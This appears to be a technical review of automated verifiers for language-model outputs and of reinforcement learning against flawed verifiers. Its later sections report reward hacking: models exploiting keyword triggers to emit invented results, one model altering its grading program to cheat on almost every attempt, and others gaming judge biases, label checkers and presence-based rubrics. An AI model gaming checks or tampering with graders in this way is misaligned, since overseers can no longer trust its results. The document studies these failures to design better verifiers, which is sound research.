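GPT-4.1 answered 60 problems from AIME, 182 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 240 multi-step tool-calling tasks from ComplexFuncBench, and 300 prompts from IFBench. Each benchmark's evaluator labelled the answers right or wrong.

A second language model then wrote up to three starting sets of Python functions. In most of the printed sets, an output passes only if every function accepts it. The search repeated the same cycle 20 times. It picked the set with the highest priority, showed a model the code with ten random false acceptances and ten random false rejections, and asked for a diagnosis. The model then wrote up to three revised sets by adding, removing or rewriting functions. The priority of a set is

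F1 + α · √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β · (number of functions) + γ · feasible

T is the total number of picks so far and t is the number of times this set has been picked, so the second term favours sets that have rarely been picked. "Feasible" is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. This condition guarantees a positive Youden index (J). Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's released software describes the condition differently, as thresholds on the precision of acceptances and of rejections. The search finally returns the set with the highest F1, or the smaller set if two scores are close.

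Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran the search on functions written by each of five models. For each model and benchmark, they tried 27 combinations of α, β and γ and reported the best run. The selected sets had one to six functions. The table gives the F1 of the starting and selected sets.

| Model writing the checks | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 28.5 → 42.6 |
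| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.6 → 73.8 | 43.7 → 56.8 | 27.7 → 62.4 | 25.7 → 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 → 62.5 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 29.4 → 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 38.8 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 49.9 | 47.9 → 84.9 | 41.1 → 51.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 → 73.1 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 39.5 → 59.1 |

The largest gain is 55.0 points, for GPT-5.4 on ComplexFuncBench.

### Starting sets that reject everything

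Some scores recur in the table, such as 38.8 on AIME. The likely explanation is that these sets give every output the same verdict. The figures appear to be macro-averaged F1, which means calculating F1 once for finding the right outputs and once for finding the wrong ones, then taking the mean. Let p be the share of outputs that are right. A verifier that rejects everything finds no right outputs, so its first F1 is 0. It finds every wrong output with a precision of 1 − p, so its second F1 is 2(1 − p)/(2 − p). The mean is

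(1 − p) / (2 − p)

By the same reasoning, a verifier that accepts everything scores p/(1 + p). GPT-4.1's accuracy on each benchmark supplies p.

| Benchmark | Right outputs | Score for rejecting everything | Score for accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7% | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.0% | 37.9 | 28.1 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 61.7% | 27.7 | 38.1 |
| IFBench | 34.7% | 39.5 | 25.7 |

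Eight of the 20 starting sets have the score for rejecting everything, if the 37.8 on LiveCodeBench is the same number rounded differently. That they did reject everything is an inference, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't call their metric macro-averaged or report the individual verdicts. The AIME starting set they print also doesn't look especially strict, since it requires only a readable final answer that agrees with a number near the end of the response. But its functions read only fields that a language model has extracted from the response, so they would reject everything if those fields were empty.

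GPT-5.4 mini's result on IFBench fits the inference closely. Its score rose from 25.7, the score for accepting everything, to 39.5, the score for rejecting everything. If the set did switch from one to the other, the search raised the score by 13.8 points while J stayed at 0. This can happen because the feasibility term affects only which set the search revises next, and the final choice depends on F1.

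The 55-point gain starts from a score of 30.1, which is lower than the 38.1 for accepting everything. The improvement over the better of the two trivial verifiers is therefore 47.0 points, which is still large. A coin toss would score about 49 on this metric on each benchmark, and 18 of the 20 starting sets and three of the selected sets score below that.

### Scores on the data used for the search

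Luck adds something to the scores in the table, because the search chose sets by their F1 on the same outputs used to compute those scores. One run can produce up to 63 sets, so 27 runs can produce about 1,700. If 1,700 verifiers each tossed a coin for every AIME output, the best of them would probably agree with about 70% of the 60 labels. AutoPyVerifier's sets are neither random nor independent of each other, so luck probably adds much less to their scores.

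One function in a LiveCodeBench starting set rejects a program for large inputs if the program contains the text "for last_diff in dp[j]". That line comes from some particular program and has nothing to do with programming problems in general.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also applied the sets, unchanged, to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The selected set beat its starting set in 16 of 20 cases. On IFBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's set scored 79.5, almost as high as on GPT-4.1's answers. This is good evidence that some sets do not depend on patterns specific to one model's answers. But the problems were the same, so the test doesn't show how the sets would perform on new problems.

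We can learn little from the ComplexFuncBench part of this test, because Flash-Lite probably got almost nothing right. Four of the five starting sets scored exactly 49.7 there, which is the score a set would get by rejecting all 240 outputs if 3 of them were correct. GPT-5.4's selected set, which had scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs, also scored 49.7.

### Which kinds survived

GPT-5.4 sorted the functions in the starting and selected sets into the seven categories described earlier. Checks for required items were less common in the selected set, while checks of internal consistency and rules of thumb about meaning or logic were more common. Format checks were the most common kind at the start, and their share grew. The shares of the other kinds changed only modestly.

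Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret this as a shift from shallow checks to structural and semantic ones. The decline in presence checks fits the belief that deeper checks predict correctness better, but the increase in format checks does not.

The count also doesn't measure how much each kind of check contributes to the verdict. A surviving function that accepts everything counts the same as one that catches half of all errors, and survivors from sets that reject everything count too. The 20 selected sets have one to six functions each, so the comparison covers only 20 to 120 functions. About one in ten of GPT-5.4's labels is wrong, so between 2 and 12 of these functions are probably mislabeled, enough to hide or create a small change.

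Functions also differ greatly in size. The best IFBench set puts 32 numbered rules into one function, which gets a single label. The rules count words, look for emojis, measure how deeply brackets are nested and compare the numbers of questions and exclamations. The search rewards combining rules in this way because it penalises the number of functions, not the number of rules.

IFBench's labels come from a program that checks instructions about form, so the best set of checks largely reconstructs that program. The set rejects lists whose bullet points begin with bold text because, according to a comment in the code, the official parser fails on them. Copying this failure makes the set better at predicting the label but possibly worse at judging whether the response followed the instruction.

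### What the printed code tests

The best AIME set has three functions. One is the "semantic" match described earlier, which compares a number from the final answer with one from the reference_answer field. It is unclear who fills in that field, and the kind of check depends on this.

The prompt for the field-extraction model contains the problem, the response and the field names, but no answer key. The released software's input format has no place for a key either, although it allows optional extra data with each example. But the instructions for writing functions include a warning against exact matching with a reference string, which suggests that a reference might have been available.

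The field can't always have been empty, because the set scored 80.1. The function rejects any response for which it has no reference, and all three functions must accept a response, so with an empty field the set would have rejected everything and scored 38.8. If the field held the official answers, the function would be an ordinary answer checker. Since AIME answers are whole numbers, the set should then have been almost perfect, unless the other two functions rejected many right responses. If the extracting model supplied the answers, the function checks agreement with that model, whatever its label. The score fits the second explanation somewhat better but doesn't settle the question.

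One function in the best LiveCodeBench set reads the number of sample tests and the number passed, and requires them to be equal. If these fields are missing, it accepts the program. This looks like an executable check, but the model that extracts the fields only reads text and can't run the tests. Unless someone supplied real results as extra data, the function either relies on the model's guess or accepts every program. The set also includes the search for words such as "probably" in comments. This is a surface check, but a model that writes such comments may well have failed to find a good solution.

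On ComplexFuncBench, the best set relies on tables of keywords. The taxi check mentioned earlier applies if the user's request contains "taxi", "cab" or "ride" and the search tool is available. The code matches these letters even inside longer words, so a request for a particular cabin class on a flight also triggers the check. A search counts as successful if the tool's reply doesn't contain a standard error message. The set also rejects agents that end with a phrase from a second table, such as "could you provide" or "unable to find". These checks don't test whether the agent searched for the right city or date.

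Yet this set has the highest score in the experiment, 96.4, which corresponds to about 8 wrong verdicts out of 240. GPT-4.1 probably failed these tasks mostly by giving up or skipping a step, which are both easy to detect from the text. A model that completed every step but used the wrong dates would still pass these checks.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave GPT-4.1 the best sets as tools, so that it could check a draft before answering.

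| Benchmark | Without the checks | With the checks | Additional right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7% | 43.3% | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.0% | 42.9% | 7 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 61.7% | 63.3% | 4 |
| IFBench | 34.7% | 51.7% | 51 |

Only the IFBench gain is large, and the tool there is nearly a copy of the marking program. The gains were measured on the same problems used in the searches, so they may not carry over to new ones. The comparison also didn't include GPT-4.1 reviewing its draft without the tools, which might have produced some gain by itself.

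### Requiring every check to pass

The usual way to combine checks is to reject an output if any check rejects it, which reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose each check accepts 95% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent.

| Number of checks | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 0.45 |
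| 4 | 81% | 6% | 0.75 |
| 16 | 44% | almost 0% | 0.44 |

Four checks predict correctness much better than one, but sixteen do slightly worse than one. Keeping the set small therefore helps accuracy as well as readability.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VERIMAP, a system that combines many checks in this way. A planning model, GPT-4.1, splits a task into steps and writes the checks for each step, some in Python and some as questions for a model judge. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, carries out the steps. If a check fails, the weaker model tries the step again, and after three failures the planner writes a new plan. Xu and colleagues compared VERIMAP with a similar system in which a single model judge decides whether each step followed its instructions.

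| Benchmark | Python checks per task | Judged checks per task | Right with single judge | Right with VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 0.25 | 7.36 | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval | 8.71 | 1.75 | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 14.15 | 2.41 | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.39 | 1.46 | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads | 10.96 | 5.07 | 29.0% | 41.2% |

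VERIMAP helped least on MultiHopRAG, where nearly all its checks were questions for a judge. When o3 did the planning, VERIMAP scored 55.8% on that benchmark and the single judge scored 65.8%. This suggests the Python checks account for much of VERIMAP's benefit elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because VERIMAP also passes data between steps in a stricter format and has a stronger model write its criteria.

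One Olympiads problem shows what a Python check can add. The task is to find a number x that never solves the following equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so the model gave both values as its answer, and the single judge approved it. VERIMAP's check substituted each value into the original equation. At x = 2 the equation becomes 16 = 0, which is never true. At x = −2 it becomes 0 = 0, which is true for every *a*, so −2 is wrong. The check rejected the answer, and the model corrected it.

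Xu and colleagues also report false positives and false negatives, apparently as shares of all tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the single judge's system got 28.38% right and had 71.62% false positives. These add up to 100%, so the judge seems to have accepted everything. VERIMAP's figures, read the same way, mean that it accepted 17 of 44 wrong programs and rejected 16 of 30 right ones, for a J of only 0.08. The high rate of false rejection is what one would expect from so many checks that must all pass. (One of the ten pairs of figures, for the single judge on HumanEval, doesn't fit this reading.)

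These error rates cover only the final outputs, not the earlier attempts that the checks rejected. On GSM8K, every wrong final answer had passed VERIMAP's checks, partly because the system retries until an answer passes. A verifier can therefore improve a system while looking almost useless on its final outputs.

### Putting cheap checks first

If every check must pass, their order affects how much computation they take but not the result. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) ordered the checks to save computation in *APIGen*, an early system for producing training examples of tool calls. A program first confirmed that each example was valid JSON and used only functions and arguments that existed. The system then ran the call and rejected the example if there was an error. Finally, a language model judged whether the call and its result matched the user's request.

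Each of four models had a target of 40,000 examples. The table covers three of the models and shows the share of examples reaching each stage that were rejected there.

| Model writing the examples | Format | Execution | Meaning | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 10.8% | 43.4% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 20.6% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 2.0% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 84.1% |

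The first two stages removed about half of the examples for DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which roughly halved the number the model judge had to check. They removed only about 10% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the strongest of the three models.

The execution stage tests only whether a call runs without an error, not whether it returns what the user wanted. If the user asks about the weather in Palo Alto and the call requests the weather in Paris, it still passes. Only the last stage could catch that mistake, and it depends on a model's judgement.

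The table doesn't show which stage matters most, because each example counts only against the first stage it fails. Many of the calls that crashed would presumably have failed the semantic check too. Liu and colleagues tested whether the later stages were useful by putting examples those stages had rejected back into the training data. Both additions made the trained models worse, especially the smaller one. The rejected examples were therefore worse on average, but nobody measured how many of them were correct.

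### Using a rule as a gate

A third arrangement uses a strict rule to decide each output's verdict and a graded score to rank outputs that received the same verdict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does this in training with a method called HERO. The rule is the answer checker math-verify, and the scores come from AceMath-7B-RM, the trained reward model mentioned earlier.

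Tao and colleagues first compared verifiers on 750 responses to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. They tried several thresholds for the reward model's score.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, as the training software verl runs it | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| math-verify, called directly | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| general-verifier, a small language model | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
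| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The rule in the first row predicts correctness best overall, but it misses almost a third of the right answers. The reward model finds most of those answers, but it also accepts many wrong ones.

HERO splits the responses to each prompt into those that the rule accepts and those that it rejects. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores to a number s between 0 and 1. The reward is then

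- (1 − β) + 2βs for an accepted response
- −α + 2αs for a rejected response

With α and β both set to 0.05, accepted responses receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05, so a rejected response always ranks below an accepted one, whatever the reward model's scores. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which those scores vary widely.

The table below shows results from Tao and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The middle column gives the average score on four benchmarks that a rule can mark, and the last gives the score on HardVerify-Math, which GPT-4o marked.

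| Reward | Easy to check | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum of the two, best weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Gate, without weighting the prompts | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Full HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sum uses the same two signals as the gate but barely improves on the rule alone, so how the checks are combined matters as well as which kinds are used. HardVerify-Math has only 250 questions, and HERO's advantage over the rule there didn't appear in every model. OctoThinker-8B, trained in the same way, scored 28.4 with HERO and 31.6 with the rule.

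The gate doesn't remove the rule's false rejections. A right answer in an unexpected form still gets at most 0.05 if the rule accepts another response to the same prompt. If the rule rejects every response, only the reward model's scores distinguish them. The usual training method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would scale even these tiny differences up to full size. The model would then learn from the reward model alone, with no protection from the gate.

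### Measuring what each kind contributes

AutoPyVerifier's printed code gives good reason to doubt the second premise of the argument for deeper checks, that a verifier's code tests the property its label names. A "semantic" match compares numbers from an uncertain source, and a test of sample results may accept programs that nobody has run. The growth of semantic labels in the selected sets is therefore weak evidence that checks of meaning predicted correctness.

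An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, could test this directly. It would split large functions into separate rules and classify each rule by its behaviour, using the two tests of depth. It would then remove one kind of rule at a time and measure how much J falls on problems the search had never seen.

Removing one kind of check at a time understates the value of kinds that overlap. If a presence check and a consistency check reject the same 60 of 100 wrong outputs, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets all 60 through. The solution is to calculate J for every combination of kinds and average how much each kind adds when it joins a combination. In this example, the two checks get equal credit. Seven kinds give only 128 combinations, and each rule has to run once on each output because its verdicts can be stored and reused.

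A second version would ban one kind of check from the start and repeat the search. If the search then found other checks that did equally well, the banned kind was useful but replaceable. Both versions would need real reference answers and test results instead of the extracted fields, because otherwise they would partly measure how well a language model extracts those fields.

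## What happens to each kind of check when a model is trained against it

The fourth premise of the argument for deeper checks is that models have not adapted their outputs to the check. Training makes this premise false because it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake. Some verifier errors only slow learning, while others leave the model worse than before training. The outcome depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

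### How errors change the reward

Let a be the false-acceptance rate and b the false-rejection rate, and let truth be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong output earns a reward of 1 with probability a, and a right output earns it with probability 1 − b. The difference is 1 − a − b, which is the Youden index (J), so one formula gives the average reward in both cases:

E[reward | truth] = a + J × truth

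If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones, wrong outputs get an average reward of 0.2 and right ones get 0.9. Training subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the constant a, the 0.2 that both kinds of output receive. The model can learn which outputs were better only from the remaining difference, J, which is 0.7.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues use this to predict how p, the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, changes during training:

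dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong outputs rises or falls. If J is above 0, the share falls towards zero, and the check's errors affect only how long this takes. If J is 0, the share has no overall tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, it rises towards one. A model that never produces a right output cannot learn, because there is no right output to reinforce.

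Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with random errors added to the rewards. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. False acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 without errors. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The formula suggests this is because frequent false acceptances make the rewards vary more when most outputs are wrong, so σ is larger and the model learns less from each step.

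Random errors can also do lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives an overall J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was higher. Many training set-ups also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. This penalty offsets a weaker reward signal sooner, and longer training may not recover the loss.

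### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random error depends only on whether the output is right, so a model cannot trigger it. A systematic error depends on some other property of the task or output, such as format or a keyword. An exploitable error is a systematic false acceptance that the model can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared these errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact verifier is easy to write for this task, so they could introduce one error at a time and still know which answers were right. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums.

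| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
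| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format did almost no harm, because the models learned to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers that contained a keyword was much more damaging, though the effect depended on the keyword. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the sum properly, so they stopped improving but kept what they had learned. Models rewarded for "python" began to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result.

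Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They score each output with the exact verifier, compare it with the other outputs in its group, and average the result over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than usual. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, including these four:

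| Rewarded phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase that goes with wrong answers does the most harm. A rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage did none, because right answers without the phrase also earned rewards and displaced it. Only some models can therefore exploit a given error. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it.

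When the verifier rewarded "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with the exact verifier. At 80%, one run began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. This is probably because a model can eventually get more reward by doing the sums. By the end of normal training, answers reached that way were right more than 85% of the time, so they would be rewarded more often than a trick that works 50% or 80% of the time, but not more often than one that always works.

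### Rewards for form, or for nothing

A random reward has a J of 0, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. But Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), models in the same family also gained from rewards for format alone and for wrong answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

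Shao and colleagues suggest that the gains from random rewards come from clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the model. They argue that with random rewards, clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen is a useful habit of reasoning in code. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen and colleagues reply that this effect is too small to explain the gains. They attribute the gains to the model's strength, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

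Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random and incorrect rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format.

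Memorisation can't fully explain the gains, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on synthetic arithmetic with OLMo-2, a model from a different family. They took one version from the end of general pre-training and another from slightly later, after some training on more task-focused text. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the stored responses came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models.

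In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. They conclude that random updates sometimes strengthen an ability the model already has but seldom uses. The best runs exaggerate the effect, because picking them requires the right answers, but the average gains were also positive.

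The dispute remains open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and problems. But it undermines a common kind of evidence for surface checks, which is that a model improves after training on a format reward. The format check may have taught the model to present answers readably, or training may have brought out an ability that a random reward would have brought out too. A useful comparison needs both a run with random rewards and test problems newer than the model.

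### Leaky test suites

Tests accept many wrong programs, so training on them might teach a model to write such programs. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the main predictions and thresholds in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In one group of five runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass about 100 extra tests instead.

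The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, but finished only 0.20 points behind on new tasks, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests. The extra reward was almost entirely a measurement error, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model but not damaged it much. The data are consistent with a true loss of up to 0.75 points. Even a loss that small could be a sizeable part of the gain, because neither group improved by more than 3 points on new tasks.

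Only about half of the programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones were wrong. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 steps in further runs with two other small models, although one of the 800-step comparisons could have missed a modest rise. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Training seems to have left these errors in place without teaching the model to produce more of them.

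How widely an error applies may explain the contrast with Egashira and colleagues' keywords. Writing "python" works on every sum, so each reward strengthens a habit that also earns rewards on all the others. A gap in the tests for one MBPP task lets through a particular mistake on that task, and learning that mistake doesn't help the model on the next task.

If a model can alter the program that grades it, one trick works on every problem. Gupta and Joshi gave Phi-4-mini this access in an experiment. Its early efforts to cheat failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another study, only two of eight models learned to cheat this way without first seeing examples. This kind of error can be removed by keeping the tests out of the model's reach, but not by adding more tests.

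### Labels, votes and proofs

A precise check can reward the wrong thing, as in the logic puzzles described earlier, where the checker accepts any answer that reproduces the labels. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B on such puzzles. They rewarded one copy using the label checker and the other using a checker that first renamed every object.

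In these puzzles, some trains go east and others west. If train0 has a red car and goes east, both the rule "trains with a red car go east" and the statement "train0 goes east" reproduce its label. Renaming train0 to t1 doesn't change its colours or other attributes, so a real rule still works, but the statement fails because no train is called train0 any more.

Helff and colleagues scored both copies with both checkers throughout training. For the copy trained on labels, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained on renamed puzzles.

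Each checker was used in only one run, with one model and one type of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the checker. The label checker judged labels correctly, but it tested only a necessary condition, and the model found a way to meet it without finding the rule. Specifying the task more closely fixed this and required no model judge or formal proof.

Majority voting becomes less reliable as training makes a model's answers more alike. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers were so varied that they seldom matched a wrong majority, so the check usually rejected them. In another study's run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

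Requiring a proof can prevent this. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the answer-proving system mentioned earlier rewards the majority answer only if it can prove that answer in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the official answers. The system accepts some wrong answers, but the model evidently did not learn to exploit this.

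### Judges and rubrics

Model judges make errors that apply across many tasks, and a model in training can exploit such errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed because the judge accepted worthless responses, most of them empty. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and the biases least related to the task took longest.

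In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubric during training. Three stronger models then graded the same responses against the same criteria.

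At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria on which a response had just begun to earn credit and counted how often all three stronger models rejected that credit.

| Judge during training | Agreement with the stronger models before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
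| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some rise is expected even without exploitation, because real improvements become rarer as training goes on, so mistakes make up more of the new credits. But results on a separate medical benchmark suggest real harm. The score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

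The better judge did not correct the rubric's flaws. On medical questions, the three strong models preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

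The rubrics' criteria may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Although a capable model applied the rubrics, much of what it checked was whether something was present. A model in training could raise its score by writing more, and its responses did grow longer and include more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the preferences come from models rather than people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

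*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one template. This might make the existing criteria harder to game, but it cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

### Why accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide

Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong output that contains a certain phrase and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of wrong outputs contain the phrase, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.99. If training raises that share to 99%, J falls to 0.01, even though the verifier is unchanged. The result of training depends on how common an error can become, and a test on a fixed set measures only its current frequency.

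Egashira and colleagues found cases where a verifier's initial error rates made it look worse or better for training than it was. In one, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so it rejected nearly all right answers at first and J was close to 0. Training still succeeded after a delay, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. In another, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the models stopped improving early. When the verifier accepted errors on one side only, its initial false-acceptance rate was lower, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed their answers steadily in one direction.

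A verifier's accuracy roughly indicates how well it will work as a reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against judges at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training against judges at least 92% accurate improved it. Finer differences in accuracy are less predictive. xVerify is far more accurate than math-verify on fixed answers, but the model trained with it was only 0.8 points better than the one trained with math-verify.

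These findings come from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model. Most were about mathematics, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. None of the surveyed researchers had trained an agent on long tasks to study the verifier's errors. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but only on sums.

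It isn't clear whether larger models would exploit more errors or fewer. On Helff and colleagues' 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini never listed cases instead of finding a rule at low reasoning effort, but it did so 32 times at medium and 83 or 84 times at high. The larger GPT-5 did so 4 times, perhaps because it could solve more puzzles properly.

### Testing a verifier before training

A developer can look for exploitable errors in a verifier before a model finds them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray generates outputs with known faults, runs them through the verifier and a stricter version of it, and examines the cases that only the first accepts. The developer then adds a check and tests again with new variations. The table shows the effect of adding checks one at a time to a deliberately weak verifier of tool calls.

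| Latest check added | Wrong calls accepted (of 500) |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool's name is right | 374 |
| The arguments' values are right | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The output contains nothing but the call | 0 |

Checking the values removed the most errors, but surface checks on the form of the call removed the last 187. The proportions depend on the faults Ray chose to generate, so they do not show how common each error would be in practice.

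Ray also tested how easily a search could find such errors from the rewards alone. With a weak mathematics verifier, the search found one within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. No language model took part, and the search chose from a fixed pool that already contained faulty outputs, so a real model might take much longer. Still, the result shows that a search can find an error without access to the verifier's code.

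Zhang's audit instead samples 16 programs per task from the model before training and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to be the ones where false acceptances later earned more rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of these rewards. The audit can find mistakes that nobody thought to generate, but only if the model already makes them.

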